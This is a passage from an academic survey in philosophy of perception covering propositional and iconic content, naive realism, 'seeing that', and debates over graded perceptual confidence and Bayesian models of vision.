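Scenarios have no subjects or predicates, so they differ from propositions if propositions are structured like sentences. But if a proposition is a set of possible worlds, the two are nearly the same. A set of worlds separates the possibilities in which the proposition is true from the rest, and a scenario does the same for those in which your experience would be correct. The main difference is that a scenario has a viewpoint marked in it. Crane classes scenarios with propositions, as abstract objects that theorists use to model experience, although he thinks that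 scenarios capture more of its detail.

### Icons and negation

Block and Burge argue that perception is iconic, meaning that parts of a perceptual representation stand for parts of the scene. If you cut a photograph of Anna in half, each half still shows part of her, but the halves of the sentence "Anna has grey eyes" do not represent halves of Anna. Burge compares the content of a perception to a phrase such as "that round red thing". This resembles McDowell's "this red cube", except that Burge does not think perceiving requires concepts.

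Icons are less flexible than sentences in some ways. Dominic Lopes points out that a sentence can describe a tomato as red all over and green all over, which no picture can show. A picture of a man in a large opaque hat cannot show whether he is bald, but a sentence can mention both the hat and the baldness. Icons also seem to lack negation and disjunction. You can photograph a red tomato, but it is hard to see how you could photograph its not being green, or its being either a tomato or an apple. Vision seems to have the same limits. A tomato can look red, and you can infer that it is not green, but not being green does not seem to be a further way for it to look.

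Crane and Mark Sainsbury each argue from the limits of pictures to a conclusion about perception. Sainsbury observes that one can negate any complete propositional content, which turns a truth into a falsehood and a falsehood into a truth, but that "there is no such thing as the negation of a picture". Grzankowski sets out the part of their argument that concerns pictures roughly as follows:

1. If nobody can assert or negate a proposition by means of a certain kind of representation, representations of that kind do not have propositional content.
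2. Nobody can assert or negate a proposition by means of a picture.
3. So pictures do not have propositional content.

One might object to premise 2 that we could agree that holding a picture against one's left cheek means that things were not as the picture shows them. But then the convention would express the negation, and Grzankowski is prepared to grant that a picture cannot *depict* something's not being so. If painting a tomato red were enough to depict it as not green, it would also be enough to depict countless other negative facts that no viewer would think of. Similarly, a landscape painting does not depict that there are no unicorns just by leaving them out.

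He rejects premise 1 instead. Some researchers have claimed that Pirahã, a language of the Amazon, lacks words for certain numbers. If so, its speakers cannot say that there are fifteen coins on a table, but what they do say is still true or false. In the same way, pictures may express many propositions but not negated ones. Kalpokas likewise argues that "This book is red" could be the content of an experience even if "This book is not red" could not.

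The part of premise 1 about assertion is no better. In *Pictures, Propositions, and Predicates*, Gregory imagines someone who uses the name "Fred" for the proposition that 2 + 2 = 4. Merely uttering "Fred" would not normally assert anything, even though the name would stand for a proposition. Conversely, you may well be able to make an assertion by holding up a photograph if everyone already knows which place and time are in question.

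These replies defeat the argument, but they don't explain why pictures and maps seem unable to represent disjunctions or negations. Heck raises this issue about mental maps. Suppose the content of a map of Boston is the set of possible worlds it fits. For any two maps, there can presumably be a third that fits exactly the worlds they both fit. But no map fits exactly the worlds that at least one of them fits, and Heck asks why not. Grzankowski suggests that depiction may depend on visual resemblance, and that nothing looks disjunctive or looks not to be the case. A similar explanation could apply to vision, which depends on light from the things that are there. Neither explanation requires a special kind of content.

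We also can't be quite certain that vision lacks negation. If you come home and your coat is missing from its hook, you might naturally say you see that it is not there. But perhaps you see only the bare hook and, because you expected a coat, conclude that it has gone. The question matters for graded perception because the rules of probability apply to negations.

### Same content, different format

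Even if Block and Burge are right that perception is iconic, its content may still be propositional. A clock with hands and a digital clock can both represent the time as ten past three, one by the angles of its hands and the other by numerals. In *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, Greenberg (2021) distinguishes icons, such as pictures, diagrams and dials, from symbols, such as words and sentences, mainly by the kinds of rules that link them to their contents. The contents themselves can be the same. In other work, Greenberg argues that for an important class of pictures the rule depends on geometrical projection from a scene onto a flat surface. The content of such a picture is a three-dimensional arrangement of objects and properties in perspective, which seems much like a scenario.

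If pictures and beliefs can share contents, it is easy to explain how people learn from pictures. Suppose a friend asks how the weather was on your holiday, and you show her a photograph of a beach in heavy rain. She comes to believe that the weather was dismal. According to Grzankowski, a philosopher who thinks that photographs have their own kind of content must explain how she gets from that content to her belief. The same goes for the step from seeing the rain to believing that it is raining.

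Someone who thinks that propositions have structure might still object. The sentence "Anna has grey eyes" divides naturally into a name and a predicate, but a photograph can be cut up in any number of ways, and none of the pieces corresponds to a predicate. If every proposition has a part that picks out a thing and a part that characterises it, it is not obvious how a photograph could express one. Jerry Fodor, for one, held that the nature of a vehicle bears on its content. But if propositions are sets of possible worlds, they are not made up of a part that picks out a thing and a part that characterises it, and the objection fails. So one cannot argue from the format of perception to non-propositional content without first deciding what propositions are.

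### Pictures as predicates

Grzankowski also gives a positive argument that pictures have propositional content. If you see a picture of a man jumping over a moving car and doubt that anyone could do this, a friend might reply, "That's possible." Grzankowski thinks only a proposition can be possible in the relevant sense, so "that" must refer to a proposition, which the picture supplies. Similarly, one can hold up Jacques-Louis David's painting of Napoleon's coronation and say, "This is not how it was." One can negate only propositions, so the painting must express at least one.

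But such remarks make sense even when the thing one points to represents nothing. A woman who comes home after a burglary may look around her living room and say "This is not how it was". The room has no propositional content, but she is using it to convey a proposition about how the furniture was arranged before. Someone who holds up David's painting may be using it in a similar way.

Gregory proposes something in between. He discusses a photograph of a train on the railway line at Duncannon, taken in the 1890s. A lawyer might use it in court to show how things looked near Duncannon at a particular time. Someone who came in late and didn't know which place and time the lawyer meant could still understand how the photograph shows things as looking "from somewhere". Gregory compares this to overhearing "he is a boy" without knowing who "he" is. You would understand the predicate, which is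 true of some people and not others, but not know what proposition the speaker had expressed. Similarly, the basic content of the photograph is a property that some viewpoints have and others lack, and adding a particular viewpoint gives you a proposition. So Crane is right that a picture can be accurate, relative to a viewpoint, without having a content that is true. But people can also use pictures to express propositions, which is why they can serve as evidence in court.

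Unlike a photograph, an experience comes with a viewpoint, that of the perceiver at the time. If this viewpoint is part of the experience's content, the content is a complete proposition. Otherwise, the content is like that of a predicate, and the propositional view is strictly speaking false. But Lewis argued that the content of a belief is a property the believer attributes to herself, such as being in a place where it is raining. If he is right, belief has predicate-like content too, so having such content does not distinguish perception from belief.

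Hill (2022), in *Perceptual Experience*, accepts part of each side's view. He distinguishes perceptual states from propositional attitudes and thinks perceptual states do not depend on concepts, but he takes their semantic values to be classes of worlds. The semantic value of a state is, roughly, what a theory assigns to the state to capture when it is accurate. The value of your experience of a tomato and a bar of soap would be the class of worlds in which things are as they look to you. Many philosophers would call this class a proposition. So one can give perception the same sort of content as belief without thinking perceiving is much like believing.

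If contents are classes of possible worlds, pictures of different impossible objects all have the same content, which is a familiar problem. A drawing of a Penrose triangle seems to show a solid object made of three straight bars, joined in a geometrically impossible way. No possible world contains such an object, so the class of worlds that match the drawing is empty. The same is true of every other impossible figure, even though these figures look quite different from one another. But beliefs in different impossibilities raise the same problem, so it is a reason to doubt that contents are classes of worlds rather than to think that perception has a kind of content that belief lacks.

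### Direct contact with objects

Travis and Bill Brewer, both naive realists, think there is no right kind of content to look for. According to Brewer, whom French quotes, seeing "consists most fundamentally in a relation of conscious acquaintance" with physical objects. On this view, you do not stand in that relation to a tomato by having a representation that refers to it.

Travis argues from generality. When you see a pig under an oak, you see one particular part of your surroundings. When you judge that a pig is under the oak, you class this situation with many others, including ones in which the pig is fatter or the tree taller. You see the pig, and your ability to recognise pigs enables you to make the judgement. Crane agrees that the pig's being under the oak is something in the world, which is neither true nor false and cannot be a premise from which conclusions follow. Unlike Travis,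 he thinks that seeing the pig also involves representing it.

McDowell complains that on Travis's account, seeing could not give you a reason to believe anything. He accuses Travis of falling for what Wilfrid Sellars called the Myth of the Given, the idea that something could justify a judgement merely because the senses supply it, without any use of concepts. Crane rejects the accusation because Travis does require concepts when you recognise the pig. Kalpokas sides with McDowell, arguing that you have no basis for recognising the pig unless your experience already presents it as a pig. But a birdwatcher can see a bird clearly and only a moment later recognise it as a dunnock. Kalpokas could say that she had already seen it as small, brown and streaked, but we could then ask how she recognised it as brown. If recognition always required an experience that had already classified the thing,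 we could never begin to recognise anything.

Illusions and hallucinations are harder for relational views to explain. If seeing is a relation to what is there, it is puzzling that the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal when they are equal. Brewer replies that they look unequal because, from where you are, they really do resemble two unequal lines at different distances. In a complete hallucination, there is no object to resemble anything. Crane thinks that an experience could be essentially the same whether or not its objects were there, and that this is the basic reason for treating experience as representation, although he does not claim to have proved it. Disjunctivists disagree, and say that seeing a pig and hallucinating one are fundamentally different, even if you cannot tell which you are doing.

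If Travis and Brewer are right, both parts of the propositional view are false, because experience has no content for anyone to represent, either outright or to a degree.

### Seeing that something is so

French argues that people can see *that* a pig is under an oak even if experience is not a propositional attitude. His argument rests on a distinction between three senses of "see". In "I just saw Jane", the word means roughly "perceive visually". In "Jane saw that Peter was right", it means something like "realise" and need not involve vision. In "I see that Jack is wearing his pink sweater again", it combines elements of both. French takes two pieces of evidence for this combined sense from the linguist Nikolas Gisborne. First, if "see" meant only "perceive visually" in the sentence about the sweater, the speaker would be claiming to have visually perceived a proposition, and propositions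 are not visible. As Frege put it, that the sun has risen is "not an object emitting rays that reach my eyes". Second, one can say "Jane saw through the window that Peter had crossed safely", but "Jane saw through the window that Peter was right" sounds wrong. This suggests that seeing that Peter has crossed safely involves vision in a way that seeing that he is right does not.

On French's account, to see that Jack is wearing his pink sweater is to know it on the basis of seeing something. It is a propositional attitude because knowledge is one, and it is perceptual because the knowledge comes from vision. "I see that Jane is tired" leaves open whether the speaker knows this because he saw her yawning or because he saw her slouching around. It also leaves open what seeing her yawn consists in, and French takes no side on that question. Searle could say that it involves an attitude to the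 proposition that she is yawning, Crane that it involves a non-propositional representation of her, and Brewer that it is a relation to Jane and her yawn.

Seeing that something is so may not always involve knowing it. Suppose you are looking at Jack's pink sweater in good light, but someone has convinced you that the lamp makes white wool look pink. You do not believe the sweater is pink, so you do not know that it is. When you find out that the lamp is normal, you might say, "So I saw that it was pink all along." French would have to treat this as a loose way of saying that you saw the sweater and its colour. If the remark is literally true, you stood in a visual relation to a proposition without knowing that the proposition was true, and the propositional view can explain this more easily than its rivals.

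## Graded perception and perceptual confidence

Crane's objections concern the propositional view's claim about content. Its claim that perception is outright would be false if a figure in the distance could look *probably* to be a friend of yours. Perception comes in degrees in several ways, but most of them are compatible with the view.

### What comes in degrees

Suppose you wake before dawn and see a scarlet dress on your chair. As the room gets lighter, the dress looks reddish, then bright red, and finally scarlet. In *Perceiving Indeterminately*, Nanay uses this example to show that perceptual content can be more or less determinate. Being scarlet is one way of being red, so an experience that represents the dress as scarlet is more specific than one that represents it only as red. Neither experience has to involve doubt. You can have an outright experience that the dress is red, just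 as you can believe outright that it is red without having any opinion about its shade.

Blur may be another case of less determinate representation. If you take off your glasses and look at a black dot, you can no longer see exactly where its edge is. On Nanay's account, your experience then represents the location of the edge less determinately, but it can still represent the dot as black.

Clarity, in the sense of how much you can make out, also varies. In *How can perceptual experiences explain uncertainty?*, Siegel (2020) describes a fog that hides the leaves of a tree but not its trunk, so you could be seeing a tree or a telephone pole. You learn less from your experience than you would on a clear day, but it may still represent the trunk outright. Similarly, a poppy in full sun looks more vivid than a grey pebble, but the pebble does not therefore look only probably grey.

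Confidence can be about what you perceive or about a decision you make based on it. Suppose an optometrist asks you to read a blurry letter, you say "E", and she asks how sure you are that you got it right. Psychologists have asked questions like this since Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow did so in 1884. Your answer expresses confidence in your decision, and it may depend on things you did not see, such as how long you took to decide. The propositional view is about perceiving the letter, so it is compatible with doubts about the decision.

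But perhaps the letter *looked* more likely to be an E than an F, before you decided anything. If so, your experience related you only to a degree to the proposition that the letter is an E. Only this last kind of grading, perceptual confidence, directly conflicts with the propositional view's claim that perception is an outright attitude, at least if the degree belongs to the attitude and not to the content.

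### Isaac, an oval and a tree

Morrison argues that perception is graded in this way. Suppose you see someone walking towards you from far away. At first you might say that it looks as though it could be your friend Isaac. At fifty metres you might say that it is probably Isaac, and at a few metres you simply say that it is him. Everyone can agree that your belief becomes more confident, but Morrison thinks that your experience does too. He points out that the two can differ. If you find out that Isaac is out of town, you stop believing that the figure might be him, but it may still look as though it could be.

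Morrison's view, perceptual confidence, is that conscious perceptual experiences themselves assign degrees of confidence. According to the rival view, post-perceptual confidence, experience represents things without degrees, and confidence arises only in belief. In a later paper, Morrison compares experience, as his rivals understand it, to a weather forecaster who tells you only whether it will rain, so you have to rely on your own opinion of the forecaster to decide how confident to be. If Morrison is right, experience is more like a forecaster who gives you a percentage, which you can adopt or adjust. Both views are compatible with the visual system computing with probabilities before you are conscious of anything.

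Some philosophers deny that anyone can see a person *as* Isaac, so Morrison also uses simpler properties. If you fix your eyes on a cross at one side of a page and try to judge how elongated an oval at the other side is, some elongations will probably seem likelier than others. Morrison thinks this difference is in how the oval looks, not just in what you think about it. Similarly, a tablecloth in candlelight can look more likely to be crimson than scarlet, and a very dim lamp can look more likely to be on than off.

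Munton (2016) defends a similar view in *Visual Confidences and Direct Perceptual Justification*, mainly because she thinks it explains how experience can justify beliefs to different degrees. In her example, you look towards a tree as the fog hiding it gradually clears. She thinks your experience may represent the same thing at two moments, but with more confidence at the later one.

Even if perception is graded, you may have full perceptual confidence that a plum is purple when you look at it in your hand at midday. People's actual credences don't always obey the laws of probability, and degrees of perceptual confidence need not either. For example, your perceptual confidence that the figure is Isaac and your perceptual confidence that it isn't might not add up to 1.

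You can believe that a cloth is more likely crimson than scarlet without believing that it is both colours. Morrison sees no reason why perception should be different. He suspects that people resist his view because they think of seeing as like painting. You cannot paint a cloth crimson all over and also scarlet all over, so it may seem that you cannot see it as both.

### What counts as perceptual

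The dispute depends on which states count as perceptual experiences. Morrison counts a state as one if it meets six conditions:

- It is conscious.
- It arises automatically.
- It is accessible to the person who has it.
- It can come apart from what the person believes.
- It concerns the objects and properties that the person perceives.
- It arises too fast for the person to notice any delay.

The feeling that the figure could be Isaac seems to pass these tests. You have it without working anything out, it is about the figure, and it remains even after you learn that Isaac is away.

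Morrison says that the label "perceptual experience" does not matter much, and that readers who use it differently can substitute another term. Defenders of the propositional view could therefore accept that a fast, automatic state assigns confidence, but deny that it is the state they were talking about. For example, they could say that you experience outright that the figure is short and has red hair, and that a quick recognitional response then supplies the "probably Isaac". This would be harder to say about the oval, since shape is one of the things that vision represents if it represents anything.

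### Completely trusting your experience

Examples like these do not show that the degrees belong to experience, because you might be reporting only your beliefs. Morrison's main argument is meant to settle this:

1. To trust an experience completely is to accept that things are just as it presents them.
2. If you completely trusted your experience of the approaching figure, there would be a point at which you were about 55 per cent confident that it was Isaac.
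3. The simplest explanation is that your experience assigned about that much confidence to its being Isaac.
4. So there is reason to think that experiences assign degrees of confidence.

In premise 1, complete trust does not have to lead to certainty. If you completely trust a doctor who is 40 per cent confident that your leg is broken, you will be 40 per cent confident of it too. The premise also doesn't require you to be able to trust an experience at will. You know that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal in length, but you can easily say what you would believe if you took their appearance at face value.

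Premise 2 is a problem for post-perceptual confidence. If your experience simply represented the figure as Isaac, trusting it should make you certain that it was him, and if it represented the figure as someone else, trusting it should make you certain that it wasn't.

A similar point applies to continuous properties, such as the oval's ratio of length to width. Suppose that ratio is about 1.6. Morrison thinks that if you trusted your experience, your confidence across possible ratios would form a bell curve peaking near 1.6. An experience that represented exactly 1.6 would make you certain of that figure. If it represented a range, say from 1.4 to 1.8, he thinks your confidence would be the same for every ratio in the range and zero outside it.

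The range specifies only that the elongation is between 1.4 and 1.8, which is consistent with a bell-shaped curve that lies wholly within those limits. A flat distribution follows only if you treat the possibilities within a range as equally likely when you have no other information. But Morrison can still ask where the bell shape comes from, since the range does not supply it.

### Five other explanations

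Morrison considers five ways in which his opponents might explain your 55 per cent confidence.

One alternative is that it is indeterminate what your experience represents. Perhaps it represents that the figure is either Isaac or Aaron, but this gives you no reason to favour Isaac slightly. Perhaps it represents a type of person of which Isaac is a borderline case. But if a friend told you that she was dating a bald man, you would hardly become more than 50 per cent confident that he was Samuel, who is borderline bald. Or perhaps your brain is in a state between representing Isaac and not representing him, like a switch stuck between on and off. Morrison says that this either fails to explain why you are 55 per cent confident that the figure is Isaac or, if the position of the switch corresponds to a level of confidence, amounts to his own view.

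Another explanation is that your experience represents the figure as Isaac, though you cannot tell that it does. But it is hard to see why you could tell this when he is near and not when he is far away. One possible answer is that your experience of him from far away is indistinguishable from an experience of Aaron. Morrison replies that it includes a faint feeling of recognising Isaac, which an experience of Aaron would lack. And if you couldn't distinguish them, you should be no more than 50 per cent confident that it was Isaac, unless you had a view about which experience was more common.

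Background belief is a more plausible explanation. You may have learned that a distant figure that looks like this turns out to be Isaac 55 per cent of the time. If so, you are using what you know to correct your experience rather than trusting it completely. But Morrison says that this does not feel like a correction, whereas discounting the apparent colour of something under a red lamp does. The inclination also persists after you learn that Isaac is away, whereas a belief about how likely the figure is to be Isaac should change. If the rule "this look means 55 per cent" were instead built into an automatic mechanism that ignores your other beliefs, the mechanism's output would be perceptual by Morrison's criteria, and there would be no need for a separate experience that represented Isaac outright.

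The fourth explanation is that experience represents colours and shapes but is too poor in content to represent Isaac. You become 55 per cent confident that the figure is Isaac because it is short like him but walks more like Aaron. Morrison answers that recognising Isaac meets all the conditions he sets for being perceptual, and that the explanation doesn't account for the oval example.

An opponent might grant that experience assigns degrees of something but deny that it is confidence. Morrison suggests calling it "emphasis" to keep an open mind. Since endorsing an experience with a high degree of emphasis makes you highly confident, the simplest hypothesis is that emphasis is a kind of confidence. A greater or lesser feeling of recognition also seems to be a kind of confidence. And if the function of perception is to represent the world accurately, the laws of probability may be an ideal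 for emphasis as well as for credence. Morrison admits that, among other differences, only credences can be irrational, because perceptual confidences are out of your control.

Morrison does not claim that these replies are decisive. He seems to have done least to rule out the rival explanation that appeals to background belief, because people use well-practised expectations without noticing. A doctor may glance at an X-ray and feel that a bone is probably broken, without being aware of relying on her training. Similarly, if your 55 per cent confidence does not feel like the result of a background belief, that is only modest evidence that it isn't.

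It is also unclear what complete trust involves. Beck (2020), in *On Perceptual Confidence and 'Completely Trusting Your Experience'*, points out that when you trust an experience, it is related to your belief rationally as well as causally, because the content of the experience is evidence for the content of the belief. Raleigh and Vindrola, in *Perceptual experience and degrees of belief*, agree, and conclude that the argument has a normative side even though Morrison says he is not discussing justification. For example, if you fully trust someone who tells you there is a 50 per cent chance of rain, it would be irrational to have any other level of confidence that it will rain.

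If trust means responding to evidence, premise 3 looks less secure. A wet pavement can be good evidence that it has probably rained, even though the pavement doesn't represent a probability. An outright experience might likewise support 55 per cent confidence. Morrison could reply that a wet pavement is evidence of rain only for people who know something about rain, but this would bring back the appeal to background belief. So the argument works only if experience can support a particular degree of confidence without background beliefs, and only if it must already contain that degree to do so.

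### Precision and confidence

Denison (2017), in *Precision, Not Confidence, Describes the Uncertainty of Perceptual Experience*, objects to Morrison's view that experiences assign degrees of confidence. She argues that any degree of confidence depends on a set of possible answers, which has to come from a question rather than from the experience itself. Suppose you see a tablecloth in candlelight and someone asks how confident you are about its colour. You might say "very", because you are sure that it is red and not blue, or "not very", because you can't tell whether it is scarlet or crimson. Your experience is the same in both cases. If experience did assign confidence without a question, every glance would have to give you hundreds of conscious confidence ratings, or Morrison would have to explain why only some questions get one.

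Her alternative is that experience is more or less *precise*, where precision is how well you can discriminate the possible values of a feature, such as distance. You can picture the visual system's response to a ball as a curve over distances, narrow if you see the ball well and broad if you don't. Suppose it is a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 8 metres with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1 metre. The curve has a single precision, but if you treat it as a probability distribution, how confident you should be depends on the question. You should be 50 per cent confident that the ball is more than 8 metres away, about 84 per cent confident that it is more than 7 metres away, and about 68 per cent confident that it is between 7 and 9.

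The example also suggests an answer to Denison's worry about hundreds of ratings. If the whole curve were part of your experience, it would determine how confident you should be about any range of distances, so you wouldn't have to store a separate rating for each one.

In *Perceptual Confidence and Categorization* (2017), Morrison replies that he and Denison mostly disagree about words. She uses "confidence" for the probability that a decision is correct, whereas he uses it for any assignment of subjective probability. For example, you might assign a probability of .55 to the figure being Isaac, decide that it is Isaac, and then assign .7 to your decision being correct because you think you are right 70 per cent of the time. Morrison agrees that experience does not assign confidence to decisions, since you see tablecloths and people, not decisions. On precision, he says that Denison's curve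 is a kind of perceptual confidence if it is part of conscious experience, and otherwise is no alternative to his view, which is about conscious experience.

But the curve could be part of experience without assigning *probabilities*. Denison compares a black dot that looks blurry because you have taken off your glasses with a black smudge seen in perfect focus. She thinks the two experiences can be identical. You could say that the dot is probably in the middle of the blur and might be nearer its edge. But the smudge really is spread out, so it would be strange to say that it is probably in the middle of itself. If the same experience fits both, it does not have to be about probabilities.

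Morrison denies that seeing a sharp dot blurrily is the same experience as seeing a smudge sharply. When you see the dot blurrily, he says, your perceptual confidence is divided among sharp-edged dots of different sizes, and you feel an inclination to refocus your eyes that you don't feel when you see the smudge sharply. The visual system can normally distinguish the two cases using cues such as whether the background is also out of focus, although it might fail to if a blurry image filled your whole field of view. This explains why the two usually seem different, but Denison could accept that explanation, because the background is part of what you see and the inclination to refocus may be a response to the experience rather than part of it.

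Morrison and Denison also disagree about the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that people can see as facing in either of two directions. People see one interpretation at a time and feel no uncertainty about it, even though the two are about equally likely. One might expect Morrison's view to predict an experience split evenly between them. According to Denison, the visual system's response to the cube has two narrow peaks, which compete until one wins, whereas its response to a blurry letter has one broad peak. Morrison says that experience assigns full confidence to one interpretation of the cube, and that the brain sometimes makes a yes-or-no choice between categories and sometimes grades them. He admits that nobody fully understands why it does one or the other. His view therefore does not yet predict which experiences will be uncertain, while Denison's account at least connects uncertainty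 with the shape of the visual system's response.

Morrison is more convincing when he says that perceivers don't need to ask themselves some questions. People automatically hear a sound as "ba" or "pa", group objects by colour, and keep track of the same object as it moves. An animal that had to ask itself whether something was a tiger might not survive. Denison herself accepts that some fast categorisation may come with confidence, though she thinks this is true of only a limited part of experience.

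### Red, but no particular shade

Nanay thinks we can describe all these cases without mentioning probability, by appealing to determinable properties, such as being red, and their more determinate versions, such as being scarlet. Philosophers and psychologists already have reason to accept determinable contents, because peripheral vision represents many properties only roughly, and attending to something lets you see it more determinately. If these contents are enough to describe the cases, the confidences that Morrison adds to them are unnecessary, and experience can still represent properties outright.

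Raleigh and Vindrola apply the same idea to Munton's fog, where the tree's outline becomes more determinate as the fog clears. They suggest that your experience also represents Isaac's build, face and hair more determinately as he approaches, and that this could explain why he looks more and more like himself. The idea applies to these features rather than to being Isaac, which is not a more determinate version of some vaguer property in the way that being scarlet is of being red.

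They also point out that imagination can be unclear in much the same way. If you visualise a red oval, it may have no particular elongation. You are not 60 per cent confident that it has one elongation and 40 per cent confident that it has another, because there is no actual oval to be confident about. If confidence does not explain the unclarity in imagination, it may not be needed to explain it in perception. This is suggestive, but the two kinds of unclarity could have different causes, because the oval on the page has a definite shape that you are failing to make out, whereas nothing determines how elongated an imagined oval is.

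The bell-shaped curve is the hardest case for these accounts, since representing a determinable property seems to leave all its determinates equally likely. Nanay denies this. If he tells you that his armchair is red and asks you to visualise it, some shades will seem likelier to you than others, because you have seen red armchairs before. He thinks seeing the dress works the same way. But past exposure would put the peak of the curve at the most common shade, whereas the peak for Morrison's oval should depend mainly on the oval in front of you. If you had mostly seen round things, a long oval would still look long. And if the likelihoods come from your memory of other armchairs, you seem to be relying on background information, not just on what the experience represents.

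Raleigh and Vindrola approach the problem through comparative looks, such as the fact that a hen with 42 speckles looks more like a hen with 40 than like one with 14. They suggest that this is because your experience represents a rough range, perhaps from 25 to 60, that includes 40 and excludes 14. This explains differences between values inside and outside the range, but not why some elongations near the middle of a range should seem more likely than others near its ends.

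A better point is that "looks more like" can describe resemblance rather than confidence. A newborn baby in perfect light may look more like John Lennon than like Paul McCartney, even though you have no doubt about who the baby is. The same may be true when a blurry letter looks more like an E than an F.

Defenders of determinable content could also appeal to noise. If the range a person perceives shifts slightly from one glance to the next, elongations near the centre will fall within nearly all the ranges, and those further out within only a few. After several glances, the person could have a bell-shaped curve of confidence even though each experience represented a range outright. This would not explain a curve produced by a single glance, unless the person already had some sense of how much their glances vary.

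Du (2025), in *The Unity and Plurality of Vague Perception*, rejects both Nanay's and Morrison's accounts of what vague experience is like. If Du is right, refuting one account would not show that the other is correct.

Nanay does not use determinable content to defend the propositional view. He observes that Morrison and Munton both seem to assume that perception is a propositional attitude, which he thinks few people now accept. They therefore challenge the claim that perception is an outright attitude, while largely taking for granted that its content is propositional.

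### Butterflies and knuckleballs

Siegel agrees with Morrison that experience may sometimes be uncertain, but she thinks it is never structured like a probability distribution. She contrasts perception with memory and imagination. It is natural to think that perceiving an apple always presents it as actually there now, remembering one as having been there, and imagining one as merely possible. If this is right, perceptual experience itself cannot be hedged.

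Siegel's possible exceptions are experiences of erratic movement. A butterfly darts left and then right, and a knuckleball, a baseball pitch that wobbles in flight, changes direction in ways batters find hard to predict. Over a second or so, you might experience the butterfly or ball as being on one path and also as being on another, where each path is a way things might or might not be. Siegel does not insist on this description. Perhaps you experience the ball only as constantly changing direction, not as being on any particular path.

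An experience can present incompatible things without being uncertain. The "magic fork", a drawing of an object that seems to have two prongs at one end and three at the other, looks impossible rather than uncertain. When each eye receives a different picture, say of a house and a face, people typically see one and then the other. This could be one uncertain experience or a series of outright ones, and Siegel thinks the choice is partly up to the theorist.

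In *Perceptual Confidence: A Husserlian Take*, Laasik uses a similar case from Edmund Husserl to support perceptual confidence. You see a figure and cannot tell whether it is a man or a mannequin. The two ways of seeing it compete, and for a while you see a man. According to Husserl, the man then looks doubtful, because the mannequin remains in the background as a competing possibility. If this description is accurate, the uncertainty is present even while one interpretation is dominant, unlike with the Necker cube. But the sense of doubt could also be a thought that accompanies an outright experience.

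The propositional view could accommodate some of these cases by changing the content. You might ex outright that the ball is on one of two paths, just as you can believe outright that your keys are either in your coat or on the table. This would not satisfy Siegel if the two paths are presented separately, each with its own hedge. It also would not explain how one path could look likelier than the other, but she denies that experience contains any such weighting.

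She first argues that it is not needed to explain why people end up uncertain. Suppose a stranger's wrinkled hands suggest that he is over 40, but his hair suggests that he is younger. You may be unsure of his age even though you are certain how his hands and hair look. So a state can make you uncertain without being uncertain itself. This weakens the case for premise 3 of Morrison's argument, at least in the Isaac example, where his height and walk might provide conflicting evidence.

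She then objects that experience lacks the features that probabilities would measure. Probabilities have a maximum, but she finds it unclear what it would be for something to seem the case to the greatest possible degree, and asks whether seeing a cat very vividly would qualify. Probabilities can also be compared, so there would have to be a fact about whether a cat with the light behind it seems to be there more strongly than a bang or an odour.

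Morrison has some reply to both objections. An experience would have maximum confidence if it left no alternative open, like that of the plum at midday, however vivid it was. A dull grey pebble could therefore reach the maximum as easily as a bright cat. If the cat and the bang both leave no alternative open, they are equal in confidence, however else they differ. The comparison is harder when both are uncertain. It is not obvious that a half-visible cat and a faint smell of gas have degrees of confidence that fit on a single scale. But people also find it hard to put numbers on their credences, and many philosophers still accept that credences exist.

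Siegel would answer that she is asking what experience is *like*, and that nobody has identified an aspect of this that these degrees describe. Morrison's definition of perceptual confidence does not require such an aspect, though he is attracted to the idea that experiences that feel the same always assign confidence in the same way. It would be hard for him to give up every link between how an experience feels and the confidence it assigns, because his case rests on how the oval and Isaac look.

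Siegel's remaining objection is that even if a few strange experiences are graded, there is no reason to model all experience on them. This counts against Morrison's suggestion that his view most naturally applies to all experiences or to none. It does less to defend the propositional view, because that view is also a claim about all experiences. If a single experience of an oval in peripheral vision assigned degrees of confidence to its possible shapes, and represented none of them outright, it would be a counterexample even if other experiences, such as seeing a purple plum, were not graded.

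## Whether human perception is probabilistic: experiments and formal conditions

Introspection has not settled whether a distant figure can *look* probably to be Isaac, so it is natural to turn to perception science. Many scientists already describe perception as probabilistic, but this could mean any of three things:

- The brain computes with probabilities when it works out what is in front of you.
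- The brain keeps whole probability distributions for later use, not just summaries such as a best guess and a margin of error.
- Conscious experiences assign probabilities.

The brain could compute with probabilities but keep only a best guess, or it could keep a whole distribution that the perceiver is not conscious of. The propositional view is about experience, so probabilistic processing in the brain directly challenges it only if experiences themselves assign probabilities.

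### A Bayesian model of seeing

The light that reaches your eyes does not determine what is in front of you. A small plate nearby and a large plate far away can cast the same image on the retina, and neurons respond slightly differently each time they receive the same image. Bayesian models treat vision as a way of making good guesses in these conditions. Suppose you are hiking at dusk and see a trail marker that must be either blue or green. A simple model has four steps:

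1. *Prior.* Before the marker comes into view, the visual system gives each colour a probability, say .3 for blue and .7 for green, because most markers so far have been green.
2. *Likelihood.* The marker causes some response in your neurons. The system estimates how probable this response would be if the marker were blue, say .6, and if it were green, say .1. These are probabilities of the response, not of the colours, and they need not add up to 1.
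3. *Posterior.* The system multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood, which gives .18 for blue and .07 for green, and then divides by the total, .25. The marker now has a probability of .72 of being blue and .28 of being green.
4. *Decision rule.* The system selects one colour. A common rule is to choose whichever has the highest posterior probability, which here is blue.

The first three steps apply Bayes' theorem. If s is a state of the world and r is the neural response, then p(s | r) = p(r | s) × p(s) / p(r).

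If your experience arises after the fourth step, you see a blue marker, and the probability of .72 is not part of your experience. The rule would also have selected blue if the probability had been .51 or .99. Byrne accepts this account and holds that the proposition you ex is the one the decision rule selects. He argues that theorists need such a rule because we see an object as having one definite shape, not a range of more and less probable shapes.

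But that is a claim about what experience is like, and Morrison disputes it. The mathematics doesn't require experience to come after the decision rule. A hiker eventually has to turn left or right, so something has to select an action, but the selection could come after an experience that assigned blue a probability of .72. The success of Bayesian models is therefore not evidence for either side.

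### The Necker cube

The Necker cube gives a better reason to think that the selection comes before experience. No reasonable prior favours one of its two orientations, so each should have a posterior probability of about .5. If experience carried these probabilities, the cube would look equally likely to face either way, but it appears to face only one way at a time.

Morrison agrees that experience of the cube does not carry these probabilities, so he and Byrne disagree about how far this generalises. Byrne thinks the cube vividly illustrates something that happens whenever we see, and he quotes Denison's remark that if we should expect a probabilistic experience anywhere, we should expect it with a figure like this. But the cube may be a special case if Denison is right that its two orientations compete in a way that the possible shapes of a blurry letter do not.

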